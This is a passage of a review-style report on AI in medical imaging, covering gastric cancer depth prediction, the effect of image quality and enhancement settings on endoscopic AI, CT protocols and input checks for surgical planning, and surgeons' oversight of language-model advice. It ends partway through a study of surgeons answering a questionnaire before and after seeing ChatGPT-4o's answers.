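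According to *Advanced Diagnostic and Therapeutic Endoscopy for Early Gastric Cancer*, guidelines recommend endoscopic removal when the risk of lymph-node spread is below 1% and the tumour can come out whole. The tumour's depth, size, cell type and any ulceration also affect the decision. A doctor can measure size on the screen and get the cell type from a biopsy, but has to estimate depth from how the surface looks.

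As in the bowel, doctors can overestimate or underestimate how deep a stomach cancer has grown. Su, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Endoscopic Diagnosis of Gastric Cancer* that overestimating the depth can lead to an unnecessary gastrectomy, with complications and a lower quality of life, while underestimating it can lead to a second operation.

Hirata, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program for Assessing the Depth*, argue that overestimating a tumour's depth is worse than underestimating it. After endoscopic removal, a pathologist examines the tissue, and a patient whose tumour was deeper than expected can still have surgery. After a gastrectomy, the pathologist may find that the tumour was shallow, but it is too late to save the stomach. *Clinicopathological Features of Advanced Gastric Cancers*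 partly supports this view. At one hospital, about 0.32% of the tumours removed endoscopically over ten years had reached the muscle layer or beyond. The group of patients studied was small, but none had a recurrence or died of the cancer during an average follow-up of almost four years.

Without AI, doctors often misjudge how deeply a tumour has invaded; Su and colleagues cite an accuracy of 73.7% for conventional endoscopy. Better prediction could spare some patients an operation. *Prediction of Submucosal Invasion for Gastric Neoplasms in Endoscopic Images Using Deep-Learning* found that, in a simulation, a model correctly identified 6.7% of gastrectomy patients as candidates for endoscopic removal.

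### How accurately AI predicts depth

*Artificial intelligence in endoscopic prediction of submucosal invasion in gastric neoplasms* (Long, Zeng and Qiu, June 2026) is a meta-analysis that pooled ten groups of test cases from seven studies. The software had to distinguish submucosal from mucosal tumours on ordinary endoscopic images. Sensitivity for submucosal invasion was 75%, specificity was 84% and the AUC was 0.87. The reference standard in every study was a pathologist's examination of the removed tissue.

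Suppose 25 of 100 patients with early stomach cancer have submucosal invasion. At these rates, the software would flag 19 of the 25 and miss six. It would also flag 12 of the 75 patients with mucosal tumours. If doctors operated on everyone it flagged, 12 of the 31 operations would be for a mucosal tumour.

Sensitivity was 79% in internal tests and 72% in tests on images from hospitals that had not supplied training images, but the margins of error overlap and Long and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. Their table of counts lists 39 true positives for a group with nine submucosal cancers, which suggests that the mucosal and submucosal labels were swapped. The group had only 56 patients, so this apparent error probably has little effect on the pooled result.

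The pathologist's diagnosis can also be wrong. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *An artificial intelligence system for comprehensive pathologic outcome prediction*, note that pathologists section surgical specimens at wider intervals than endoscopic ones, so they may miss a small area of submucosal invasion. The boundary in these tests also does not quite match the treatment decision, because endoscopic removal often cures tumours that have grown less than 500 micrometres into the submucosa.

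In September 2026, Hirata and colleagues published an evaluation of Deepth EGC, a program that predicts how deeply stomach cancers have invaded. Their hospital in Okayama developed it with a software company, and it is now sold in Japan as an approved medical device. They tested it on 204 early stomach cancers, and two pathologists established the true depth from the removed tissue. The program correctly classified 124 of 136 mucosal cancers (91.2%) and 45 of 68 submucosal cancers (66.2%). It labelled the other 12 mucosal cancers as submucosal, which could have led to unnecessary surgery, and the other 23 submucosal cancers as mucosal.

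Hirata and colleagues counted mucosal cancers as positive, so their 91.2% sensitivity is the share of mucosal cancers the program identified correctly. Long and colleagues counted submucosal cancers as positive, so their 75% sensitivity should be compared with the program's 66.2% specificity. A doctor who compared the two sensitivities would wrongly conclude that the program misses fewer deep tumours than average.

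The program classifies at least five images of each tumour separately and takes a majority vote. A tie counts as mucosal, which favours endoscopic removal. The program recognised submucosal invasion in 10 of the 20 cancers where it was slight and 27 of the 37 where it was deeper. The ten deeper cancers that it labelled mucosal are the most worrying errors, since those patients would probably have needed surgery.

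Models for the bowel have a similar weakness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, describe one that sorted bowel tumours into those suitable for endoscopic removal and those needing surgery. Its overall accuracy was 90.3%, but it classified only 51.2% of the deeply invasive early cancers correctly. The images also included 300 advanced cancers and many growths that were not yet invasive, which are easier to sort. As with the bowel model that Cheang and colleagues list, the high overall accuracy hid poor results on the tumours for which a doctor would most want help.

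### The same image at 16 enhancement settings

Jong, Kusters and colleagues ran two AI systems on the same images with different processing to isolate the effect of the processor. One system looked for neoplasia (early cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it) in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The other classified small bowel polyps as either harmless or neoplastic, meaning that they could become cancerous. The researchers had 6,223 Barrett's images from 906 patients and 3,288 polyp images from 969 patients, and kept a fifth of the patients in each set for testing.

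All the images came from one model of Olympus processor, which offers two types of enhancement, A and B, each with eight strengths. Type A brings out fine patterns by increasing contrast and sharpness, and type B brings out even finer patterns more subtly. Nearly all the Barrett's images used setting A5, and the polyp images used A3 or A5. The researchers used software built to reproduce the processor's output to convert every test image to all 16 settings. The tissue, camera angle and lighting stayed the same, so only the processing could change the results.

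| Measure | Original images | Range over 16 settings | Range after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's sensitivity | 90% | 83–92% | 89–91% |
| Barrett's specificity | 89% | 84–91% | 90–91% |
| Polyp sensitivity | 79% | 78–85% | 78–80% |
| Polyp specificity | 63% | 45–63% | 55–63% |

Depending on the setting, the Barrett's system missed 8 to 17 of every 100 images with neoplasia, and the polyp system wrongly labelled 37 to 55 of every 100 images of harmless polyps as neoplastic. The polyp system's specificity was highest on the original images, so a hospital that relied on the original test would probably have expected a higher specificity than it got.

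A fixed cut-off may explain part of the variation. The researchers chose each system's cut-off on images with the original settings and kept it for the other settings. If stronger sharpening raises the scores of all polyps, more neoplastic polyps will cross the cut-off, but so will more harmless ones. This would fit the polyp results, in which sensitivity rose as high as 85% and specificity fell as low as 45%, although the summary figures do not show whether both happened at the same setting.

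The original settings were moderate, and training on an extreme setting made the systems less reliable. A Barrett's system trained only on A8, the strongest type A setting, had a sensitivity between 66% and 89% across the 16 settings. A polyp system trained only on B1, the weakest type B setting, had a specificity between 31% and 61%.

The researchers then retrained both systems on copies of the training images at every setting. This nearly eliminated the variation in the Barrett's system. For polyps, the range in sensitivity shrank from seven percentage points to two. The range in specificity shrank from 18 points to eight, but that reduction could have been due to chance (p = 0.19). The polyp system's specificity on the original images stayed at 63%, so more than a third of the harmless polyp images still produced a false alarm.

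The test after retraining was also fairly easy, because the same software generated the settings for training and testing, so none of the processing was unfamiliar to the systems. Jong and colleagues call the method a quick fix and would prefer one that also works for settings manufacturers have not yet developed. They tested only still images from one manufacturer, and converted them after the examination instead of recording them at each setting.

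### Clean, blurred and badly lit images

The effect of the endoscopist's technique was much larger. Jong, Jaspers and colleagues trained a Barrett's system on high-quality still images that experts had taken at 15 specialist centres. They tested it on video frames from 117 other patients, 61 of whom had neoplasia. For each patient they chose three frames of the same place in the oesophagus, one each of high, moderate and low quality. The poorer frames had faults such as blur, bad lighting, mucus on the lining or an oesophagus that the endoscopist had not fully expanded.

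Sensitivity was 85% on the high-quality frames, 62% on the moderate-quality ones and 47% on the low-quality ones. The table shows the results as errors per 100 patients, before and after the researchers retrained the system.

| Image quality | Missed per 100 with neoplasia: before | After | False alarms per 100 without neoplasia: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 12 | 33 | 19 |
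| Moderate | 38 | 13 | 22 | 16 |
| Low | 53 | 22 | 17 | 23 |

Before retraining, false alarms became less common as the images got worse. Jong and colleagues suggest that the system had learned to associate neoplasia with sharp, well-lit pictures, so it tended to classify blurred or dark ones as healthy. This is dangerous because an endoscopist who gets no alert has no obvious reason to look again, whereas many false alarms may lead them to suspect the software.

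On the moderate-quality frames, the AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, even though the number of missed patients more than doubled because many more diseased frames scored below the cut-off. On the low-quality frames, the AUC was 0.71. The model ranked diseased frames above healthy ones less reliably, so a different cut-off could have recovered only part of the lost performance.

The researchers made three changes when they retrained the model. They replaced the still images with about 12,000 video frames of mixed quality from the same patients. They pretrained the model on more than five million general endoscopic images instead of everyday photographs. They also used a newer network design. Together, the changes raised sensitivity to 88% on high-quality frames, 87% on moderate-quality frames and 78% on low-quality frames.

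The varied video frames reduced the system's dependence on image quality the most. A smaller set of frames, the same size as the original set of stills, showed a similar trend, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Preliminary training alone raised the AUC to 0.95 on high-quality frames but only to 0.76 on low-quality ones, widening the gap. The new network design alone lowered the AUC on low-quality frames to 0.64, perhaps because that kind of network needs more training data.

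Even with all three changes, the system missed 22 of 100 patients with neoplasia on low-quality frames and 12 on high-quality ones. Adding artificial blur and lighting changes to the training images had not helped much in preliminary experiments. Simulating enhancement settings worked better, probably because a setting is a calculation that software can reproduce exactly. Mucus and folds hide tissue, and software cannot restore what the camera did not record. The endoscopist can often solve this during the examination by rinsing the lining or adding gas, then taking another picture.

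Results in ordinary hospitals may be better or worse than these figures. Even the poor-quality frames came from videos that experts had recorded at specialist centres, and the researchers picked them by hand to represent each level of quality. The training set was also much smaller than the one used for the group's main Barrett's system, so these error rates may not apply to the best available software.

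### Does a poorer image change the predicted depth?

Neither experiment by Jong and colleagues tested software that estimates tumour depth. A Barrett's system that misses a cancer in a blurred image delays the diagnosis, whereas a depth model affects how doctors treat a tumour they have already found. Depth estimates could be more sensitive to image quality than cancer detection is, because mucosal and submucosal cancers look more alike than cancer and healthy lining do. But no published experiment seems to have tested a depth model on the same stomach tumours at several enhancement settings or levels of image quality.

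The closest evidence compares still images with video. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *An Optimal Artificial Intelligence System for Real-Time Endoscopic Prediction of Invasion Depth*, trained a model on still images from a hospital in Seoul. It correctly classified 82.5% of new still images of mucosal cancers and 82.9% of those of submucosal cancers. They then ran it on video clips of 44 mucosal and 23 submucosal cancers and averaged its output over each clip. It classified all 23 submucosal cancers correctly, but only 11 of the 44 mucosal ones. If doctors had followed these classifications, 33 patients with mucosal tumours might have had unnecessary surgery.

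The model's estimated probability of each depth also often swung from one extreme to the other within a clip, so a doctor who froze the video could get "mucosal" from one frame and "submucosal" from another frame of the same tumour. Kim and colleagues note that such a model would appear accurate if somebody selected the frames it got right.

They then built a second model that learned from video and analysed seven consecutive frames at a time. It correctly classified 36 of the 44 mucosal cancers and 21 of the 23 submucosal ones, and its output varied much less within a clip. This model had different training images as well as access to changes over time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The stills and the clips also showed different tumours. The clips were of relatively good quality because the researchers had left out scenes with bleeding or instruments and kept only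 stretches in which software could detect the tumour for more than five seconds.

Lee and colleagues trained a model on both stills and videos and found no significant difference in its performance between the two. Its sensitivity for submucosal invasion was 82.4% on stills and 80.4% on video. The problem in Seoul may therefore have been a lack of video in training rather than video itself.

But the model by Lee and colleagues did much worse at a second hospital. It recognised 45 of 54 submucosal cancers (83.3%) in the test at its own hospital and 41 of 77 (53.3%) at the other. The second hospital's archive stored images at 640 × 480 pixels and the first hospital's at 1920 × 1080, nearly seven times as many pixels. Lee and colleagues think the lower resolution explains part of the fall, but they did not test this by shrinking their own images. The patients also differed, and the model may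 have fitted its training data too closely.

The table puts all these results on the same scale, whichever depth the original study counted as positive.

| Test | Submucosal classified as mucosal, per 100 | Mucosal classified as submucosal, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, pooled | 25 | 16 |
| Hirata and colleagues | 34 | 9 |
| Lee and colleagues, own hospital | 17 | 9 |
| Lee and colleagues, second hospital | 47 | 19 |
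| Kim and colleagues, still-image model on stills | 17 | 18 |
| Kim and colleagues, still-image model on video | 0 | 75 |
| Kim and colleagues, video model on video | 9 | 18 |

A change of images can make the software more likely to overestimate or to underestimate a cancer's depth. At the second hospital in the study by Lee and colleagues, the larger increase was in submucosal cancers misclassified as mucosal, which would lead to incomplete treatment. In the Seoul videos, the errors would have led to unnecessary surgery. A clinician therefore cannot correct for an unfamiliar image by assuming that the software always errs in the same direction.

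The type of light may also matter. Narrow-band imaging uses blue and green light to make surface blood vessels stand out. Liu and colleagues describe a model that predicted whether endoscopic removal would cure large growths in the bowel. Its accuracy was 94.3% with narrow-band images and 76.0% with white light, but the study had only 76 growths from one centre. Su and colleagues describe a study of 1,084 stomach tumours that used a separate model for each of three types of image to estimate tumour depth. Accuracy was 94.5% with white light, 94.3% with narrow-band imaging and 95.5% with a blue dye. Training a separate model for each type may have prevented a larger difference.

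Su and colleagues also warn that models trained on one brand of endoscope often do worse on others. Hirata and colleagues found no sign of this in their program, which recognised 66.7% of submucosal cancers on Olympus images and 64.7% on Fujifilm images. But the Fujifilm figure comes from only 17 submucosal cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 83%.

Hirata and colleagues also excluded tumours without clear images. Experts chose the images under rules that barred those with severe bleeding, motion blur, glare or debris. The program's approval in Japan therefore does not show how well it works on the kind of image that caused most of the misses in Barrett's oesophagus.

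## What would it take to standardise the images?

Standardising images can mean four things. A hospital can have its staff take images in the same way, record the settings in the image file, convert images to a common appearance afterwards, or run an input check, which tests before planning whether an image is good enough and of the kind the model was built for. Doing one of these does not achieve the others. For example, a file can accurately record settings that were wrong when the image was taken.

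Makers of implants and surgical robots publish detailed rules for hip and knee scans, but there is little evidence on how much these rules improve plans. The relevant experiments come from radiotherapy and endoscopy, and the one surgical series reporting a benefit from more consistent imaging does not appear to have used AI.

### Fixing how staff take the images

An acquisition protocol is a list of settings and instructions that radiographers follow for every patient. *Imaging Protocol* (2026) contains the scanning instructions for hip replacement with Stryker's Mako robot. An imaging council re-approved these instructions in January 2026. The patient lies face up with ankles and knees aligned, and the radiographer feels for the bony points at the front of the pelvis to check that it is level. The scan covers the whole pelvis and at least 180 mm of thigh bone below the lesser trochanter,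 a bony bump near the top of the bone. A coarser scan covers both knees.

Other companies give different CT instructions. The table compares the Mako instructions with restor3d's *Hip CT Protocol Quick Reference* (2024), Zimmer Biomet's *CT Protocol for PSI and Signature Guides*, which is for knee-cutting guides, and Waldemar Link's *CT protocol* (2025), which is for custom implants.

| Requirement | *Imaging Protocol* (hip) | restor3d (hip) | Zimmer Biomet (knee) | Waldemar Link (hip) |
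|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices | 0.5–1 mm apart | 1 or 1.25 mm thick | 1.5 mm thick or less | 2 mm thick or less |
| Kernel | Bone | Bone | Standard or soft tissue, never bone | Not stated |
| Coverage | Pelvis, upper thigh bone, knees | Pelvis to mid-knee | Pelvis to heel, or separate scans of hip, knee and ankle | Pelvis, upper thigh bone, knee, ankle |
| Oldest scan allowed | 8 weeks | Not stated | Not stated | 3 months |

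The companies give conflicting instructions on the reconstruction kernel. None of them explains its choice, but each company's software presumably works best on the kind of image its developers had. A hospital that uses two of these products can make both versions of the images from one scan, but only until the scanner deletes the raw data, which restor3d asks hospitals to keep for as long as possible.

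The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 19233-1, a standard for knee scans, in 2017 and confirmed it in December 2025. Its introduction acknowledges that scanning conditions differ among hospitals (ISO, 2017). The standard strongly recommends validating the software if slices are more than 2 mm thick or more than 1.5 mm apart, and asks for an appropriate kernel. Meeting the standard does not guarantee that a scan suits a particular program. For example, a scan with 2 mm slices can fall within the thickness limit but still be too coarse for Zimmer Biomet's knee guides.

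*ESR Essentials*, the European imaging informatics guidance, recommends settling the slice thickness, viewing plane and contrast phase before segmentation starts, and rates the evidence for this as moderate. Its general rule is to use the slice thickness radiologists already use when they view the structure from several directions. It suggests slices of 2 mm or less for analysing a tumour's texture, while 5 mm or more can be enough for measuring body fat and muscle.

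A company can also test the scanner in advance. Zimmer Biomet's *Signature ONE Scanning Protocol*, for shoulder replacement, requires a sample scan before the hospital sends its first patient. In this system, AI segments the shoulder and the surgeon then approves the plan, according to Innolitics' *Signature ONE System*, a copy of the product's US clearance record. A sample scan can reveal wrong settings but cannot rule out movement by later patients.

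### Recording the settings in the file

Hospitals store most scans in a common file format called DICOM. Each image has a header with fields that describe the patient, the scanner and the settings. Planning software can read the header almost instantly, but some of the most useful fields may be empty or missing.

DICOM fields come in three main types. Type 1 fields must have a value, type 2 fields must be present but can be empty, and type 3 fields are optional. In NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), an edition of the standard, slice thickness is type 2 and holds only a nominal value. The distance between slices is type 3. The position of each slice is type 1, so software can always calculate the distance for itself:

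spacing = |(p₂ − p₁) · n|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the positions of two neighbouring slices, and n is a vector of length one at right angles to the slices. In a scan straight across the body, the formula gives the difference between the two positions along the table. For example, slices at −120.0 mm and −126.5 mm are 6.5 mm apart.

In the forum thread *Tag (0018,0050) Slice Thickness does not correspond to what I calculate*, a user of the free program 3D Slicer described a scan whose header gave a slice thickness of 5 mm, although the slice centres were 6.5 mm apart. Both figures can be correct, because the scan can leave 1.5 mm of tissue unrecorded between neighbouring slices. An input check therefore needs both thickness and spacing. It should also compare the spacing along the whole scan, because a sudden doubling suggests that a slice is missing.

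The kernel is harder to check. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026) makes the kernel field optional and defines it only as a label, and manufacturers use different labels for similar kernels. Stryker's *TMJ Concepts CT Scanning protocol*, for jaw-joint implants, specifies "Standard" on GE scanners, "B" on Philips, "H30s" on Siemens, and "FC30" or "FC03" on Toshiba. Software needs a table to translate between these labels, and somebody has to update it when a manufacturer introduces a new label.

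Another optional field records whether the scanner reduced the streaks caused by metal. If the field is absent, the scanner may or may not have done so. *ESR Essentials* says that the header should also give the contrast phase, and suggests asking radiologists to identify it if it is missing.

The guidance also recommends saving the software's outlines in a format called DICOM SEG, which links them to their source images. A surgeon who doubts a vessel in a 3D model can then open the images it came from, even if the patient has had several scans.

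### Converting images to a common appearance

Harmonisation changes images after the scan so that they look as if they came from the same equipment. Resampling, the simplest method, recalculates an image on a new grid. *ESR Essentials* accepts resampling 1.2 or 1.5 mm slices to 3 mm for consistency. That may be reasonable for measuring organ volume, but it discards detail a surgeon might need to find a small vessel.

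Style transfer is a more ambitious approach, in which a neural network learns the colours, contrast and texture typical of one machine, then redraws another machine's images to match. *Gastrointestinal endoscopic image style transfer using EndoStyle to improve artificial intelligence prediction* (Troya, Kafetzis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for colonoscopy, built from 239,875 images recorded with five video processors. The researchers had no recordings of the same bowel on two processors, so the network could not learn from matched pairs.

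In early experiments, some flat polyps disappeared from the redrawn images because the network could not separate them from the surrounding lining. The researchers then penalised the network in training whenever it changed the apparent depth of the scene or the outline of a polyp. To test the result, they asked 22 endoscopists which still images came from the same examination as a short video. The endoscopists chose 88.8% of the images that did, 86.5% of the converted images and 12.3% of unconverted images from other processors.

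Troya and colleagues converted copies of a polyp detector's training images to match the processor the detector would run on, then trained the detector on both the copies and the originals. They did not convert patients' images during examinations. They used complete colonoscopy videos from two Olympus processors to compare this detector with one trained only on the originals.

| Result per video frame | 101 videos: originals only | With converted images | 12 videos: originals only | With converted images |
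|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.8% | 40.8% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 98.2% | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Change in false alarms | – | 43% fewer | – | 41% fewer |

A detector can miss a polyp in half the frames and still find it in the others. In the larger set, the detector trained on the originals found all 93 polyps in at least one frame, while the detector that used converted images missed five, all flat. The latter also missed one of 24 polyps in the smaller set. Fewer false alarms may make a detector less distracting, but endoscopists also easily overlook flat growths.

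In the larger set, the two detectors' curves of precision against sensitivity largely overlapped, so raising the original detector's cut-off might have removed many of the same false alarms. In the smaller set, the curves had different shapes, so the converted images may have changed what the detector learned.

Converting the image that a clinician uses for planning would be riskier than converting one training image among thousands, because a bad conversion could hide the patient's tumour. EndoStyle also treats the pattern of blood vessels as part of a processor's style, so it may alter a feature that doctors use to judge a tumour.

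### Refusing images that fail a check

*The development and ex vivo evaluation of a computer-aided quality control system* (Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-quality check for software that detects cancer in Barrett's oesophagus. Three neural networks assess whether each video frame is clear, whether the lining is clean and whether the oesophagus is open. The researchers trained the networks on 7,463 images from 359 patients, and the networks agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The cancer-detection software does not analyse any frame that fails one or more of these checks.

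The researchers tested the check on 1,513 stored frames from 97 patients, chosen to cover a wide range of quality. It rejected 640. On the frames that passed, the detector's sensitivity was 90%, compared with 82% on the full set. Specificity stayed at 75%.

The detector itself had not improved. The check refused 442 of the 956 frames that showed neoplasia, and the detector would have flagged 73% of the refused frames. It flagged about 786 of the 956 without the check and about 462 with it, so sensitivity across all 956 frames fell from 82% to 48%.

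A refusal does little harm if the endoscopist responds by improving the view and looking again. Only two patients had all their frames refused, so most would have had another chance of detection even without a second look. But the test used stored images, so it could not show how endoscopists would respond. They would also need to know why a frame was refused. The detector missed more neoplasia in blurred or dark frames and when the oesophagus had collapsed, whereas a dirty lining mainly caused false alarms. The display designed for the system shows a separate rating for each fault.

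A check can also examine what the software has drawn. *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models* (Jin, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for programs that outline parts of the heart before radiotherapy. The monitor predicts the Dice score of each new outline without an expert's outline for comparison.

The monitor takes four measurements. A neural network condenses the scan into 256 numbers, which the monitor compares with those from ordinary scans. The monitor also measures how far the heart's average brightness is from normal and how grainy the image is. Lastly, a second network, trained only on experts' outlines, redraws the program's outline as a normal-looking heart. A large difference between the two outlines suggests the program has drawn an abnormal shape. A formula fitted to data from 120 patients then converts the four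 measurements into a predicted score.

Jin and colleagues tested the monitor with 19 segmentation models and about 60 other patients. Its predictions were off by an average of about 0.04 on the Dice scale, compared with 0.045 when it used only the shape measurement, so examining the image as well added little. The monitor also separated good outlines from poor ones with 97% accuracy. However, "poor" meant an average score below 0.4 across nine parts of the heart, so one badly drawn valve could escape notice if the other eight parts were good.

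Which image faults matter depends on the model. Contrast dye lowered the scores of the 18 models with a conventional design by 0.19 to 0.47, and heavy artificial noise lowered them by 0.07 to 0.41. Neither significantly affected the one transformer, a newer design. Slice thickness and kernel made no significant difference to any model, perhaps partly because the software first converted every scan to 2 mm voxels. The general comparison of a scan with ordinary ones barely detected the contrast dye, so the researchers had to measure brightness separately. A check for unusual images can therefore miss a change that makes a model fail.

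Training the 2025 heart model on scans with and without contrast reduced the original problem. The same year, *ESR Essentials* recommended that hospitals using AI segmentation track its accuracy and the time radiologists spend correcting it.

### A worked example for a hip scan

An input check for joint replacement could use the header, the image and the surgeon's request. The limits in the table come mainly from the Mako instructions, while the tests and responses illustrate one possible design.

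| Check | What the software tests | Limit | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Whether the request, file and anatomy agree | Left, right or both, stated in the request | Stop until a clinician confirms the side |
| Coverage | Whether the required bones are in the scan | Whole pelvis, 180 mm below the lesser trochanter, both knees | Stop and request the missing region |
| Slice thickness | The header value and the calculated spacing | 1 mm for the hip | Request thinner slices from the raw data |
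| Kernel | The label and the measured sharpness | Bone | Request a bone version from the raw data |
| Movement | Steps or double edges in the bone surface | None visible | Stop and request a complete new scan |
| Metal | Streaks across bone or landmarks | Landmarks clearly visible | Request metal-artefact reduction; if that fails, plan without the software |
| Scan date | Days between scan and operation | 56 days | Hold the plan until the surgeon accepts the scan or orders another |

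Suppose a scan arrives with 1.25 mm slices and a soft-tissue kernel, taken 70 days before the operation. The radiology department can correct the slice thickness and kernel without another scan if it still has the raw data. The scan is also two weeks too old. A surgeon might accept that for a patient with slowly worsening arthritis, but not for one who has since fallen and broken the hip. If the hospital postpones the operation, the software has to check the scan's age again.

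The age limits for scans have little published support. Waldemar Link accepts hip scans up to three months old and knee scans up to one month old, citing "many years of experience". According to Innolitics, the limit for one of Zimmer Biomet's bone-model programs is six months. A surgeon can reasonably treat a scan that exceeds the limit as a reason to ask what has changed since it was taken, but should always stop the plan if the scan shows the wrong leg.

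For a knee, the software would need different limits. Movement between scans is a particular danger because Zimmer Biomet allows the hip, knee and ankle to be scanned separately, and each scan can look perfect while the line from hip to ankle is wrong. Zimmer Biomet says movement invalidates the scan, and restor3d tells radiographers to repeat every region if they detect any movement. If the other leg contains an implant, Zimmer Biomet recommends raising that knee to keep the implant's streaks away from the side being planned.

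The best time to run the check is while the patient is still on the scanner table, which is when restor3d asks staff to review the images. A radiographer can then repeat a blurred scan within minutes. If the planning company finds the fault days later, the patient has to come back.

Seven tests together can also reject many good scans. If each test wrongly fails just 2% of good scans, independently of the others, about 13% of good scans will fail at least one. Letting a person approve small departures from the requirements is one way to limit this. Acumed's *CT Scan Protocol* (2026), for jaw and skull surgery, sets a maximum slice thickness of 1 mm but accepts up to 1.5 mm with approval.

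### Fewer changed plans in Madrid

One surgical series suggests that consistent imaging could reduce how often surgeons have to change their plans. *B-onic Platform* (Cebrián-Carretero, Borjas Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reported on 308 operations that a Madrid hospital planned with a new digital system between 2020 and 2024. About a third were on the face and jaws, and a quarter were orthopaedic. Surgeons changed the plan during the operation in 11 cases (3.6%), compared with 12.2% among 146 patients from 2018 and 2019.

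Most of the changes came early and involved incomplete images or unexpected anatomy. After the first 50 cases, the rate stayed below 3%. Cebrián-Carretero and colleagues say this coincided with a more experienced team and more consistent imaging protocols.

If "early" means the first 50 cases, at least six of the 11 changes happened then, a rate of at least 12%. That is about the same as before the hospital had the system, so the later fall in the rate would be due more to how staff used the system than to its introduction.

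The study cannot show whether experience or imaging made the difference, because both improved over the same period. An experienced engineer may draw a better plan from the same scan, and may also be quicker to send a bad scan back. To separate the two effects, the hospital would have needed to record whether each scan met the protocol, then compare good and poor scans handled by equally experienced teams. It could also have introduced the imaging rules in different departments at different times.

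The comparison with earlier patients is weak too. The researchers checked each reported change against the new system's planning log, which did not exist in 2018. They did not count minor adjustments, and they excluded operations in which the surgeon did not use the printed model or guide, so they may have missed cases in which the surgeon abandoned the plan entirely. Some of the authors also had ties to the system's developer, although the paper states that company staff took no part in assessing outcomes.

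The planning does not appear to have used AI. Semi-automated software made the first segmentation, biomedical engineers corrected it by hand under a surgeon's supervision, and the paper lists AI segmentation as a future development. The series therefore suggests that better scans may help a careful human team, but it does not show how often surgeons would need to change an AI-generated plan.

### Strict rules or tolerant software?

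Some developers try to standardise the images, and others train models to handle varied ones. *ESR Essentials* supports both approaches. It sets rules for consistency, but also says that staff should exclude an image only when severe faults make it unusable, and that AI models should perform reasonably well on imperfect images.

Strict rules can exclude the patients who are hardest to plan for. The Madrid series left out patients with incomplete images and emergencies with no time for digital planning. According to the Mako instructions, metal in the pelvis or upper thigh bone may make a good enough scan impossible. Zimmer Biomet's knee protocol is for scanners that record at least 16 slices at once, which a poorer hospital may not have. None of these protocols reports how many patients it excludes.

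Tolerant software could include more of these patients, but some images still reduce its accuracy. The transformer tested by Jin and colleagues handled contrast dye and noise, but its Dice score fell by 0.04 in patients with unusual anatomy or non-metal implants. The Barrett's system retrained on varied images still missed some cancers on poor-quality frames. A tolerant model therefore still needs an input check, though the check can accept a wider range of images.

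Much of the disagreement goes away if hospitals separate the image differences they can control from those they cannot. A radiographer can easily choose the right kernel and slice thickness, so there is little reason to rely on the software to compensate for the wrong settings. Scans will still differ because patients' arteries vary and some patients have old hip implants. Developers need to train and test their models on such patients, and hospitals need another way to plan when the software cannot process a scan.

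Hospitals could also record which patients are refused and why. If most refusals are for the wrong kernel, the radiology department can fix the problem by changing a scanner preset. If most are for metal, stricter scanning rules will not help, and the hospital needs software tested on patients with implants.

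## How often do doctors follow wrong AI advice?

An input check will not stop every bad plan, so the clinician who approves the plan has to catch the rest. When the AI's advice was wrong, doctors in experiments let the error through about 8% to 80% of the time. The range is wide partly because some errors were much easier to spot than others, and partly because researchers counted different things.

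None of these experiments tested whether surgeons would approve an implant plan or a vessel map containing a deliberate error. The closest evidence comes from surgeons judging written advice from language models, and the rest concerns drug treatment and diagnosis.

### Surgeons judging written advice

Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, tested how well heart surgeons could judge advice from five language models. Three senior surgeons wrote 15 complex cases, each with a question and a reference answer. Five other senior surgeons then rated the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. For each answer, they responded to ten yes-or-no questions on matters such as patient safety and invented facts, giving 3,750 ratings in all. Afterwards they read the reference answers and could change any rating.

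The surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes, so their first ratings were more often too generous than too harsh. These percentages include ratings of good answers, which had no errors to miss. On patient safety, about 49% of the final ratings were "no". The surgeons had changed 9.46% of their safety ratings from yes to no, so roughly one in five of the final "no" ratings had started as a "yes".

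The case with the most yes-to-no changes (27.2%) was about implant size. A surgeon repairing a leaking mitral valve sews a ring around it to restore its shape, and the models had to choose the ring's size from ultrasound measurements. Four of the five recommended 30–32 mm and gave detailed, orderly reasoning, but the reference answer was 36–38 mm. A ring that is too small can block blood leaving the heart or fail to stop the leak.

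In another case, a patient was deteriorating after a Fontan operation, which routes blood from the body's veins to the lungs without a pumping chamber. The patient needed more fluid, but GPT-4 recommended a diuretic, which removes fluid. The rest of its analysis was largely correct.

The reference answers may have swayed the surgeons as well as informed them. Some may have changed a rating out of deference to colleagues, which the study would count as a missed error. Agreement among the five raters was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08 before they saw the reference answers and 0.13 afterwards, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The surgeons also rated text without seeing images and made no treatment decisions.

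All five models are now out of date, but a better model does not necessarily make oversight easier. The weakest of the five, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, had a median score of 0.521 out of 1, and surgeons changed 9.46% of its ratings from yes to no. The strongest, O1, scored 0.896, and surgeons changed 6.49% of its ratings from yes to no. O1 made far fewer errors, but the share of ratings changed this way was only about a third lower. O1's remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

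Gęca, Roviello and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability*, studied whether AI answers change surgeons' opinions. At a conference in Siena, 58 surgeons answered a questionnaire about when an operation can remove an advanced stomach cancer. They then saw ChatGPT-4o's answers, labelled as such, and 48 completed the questionnaire again.

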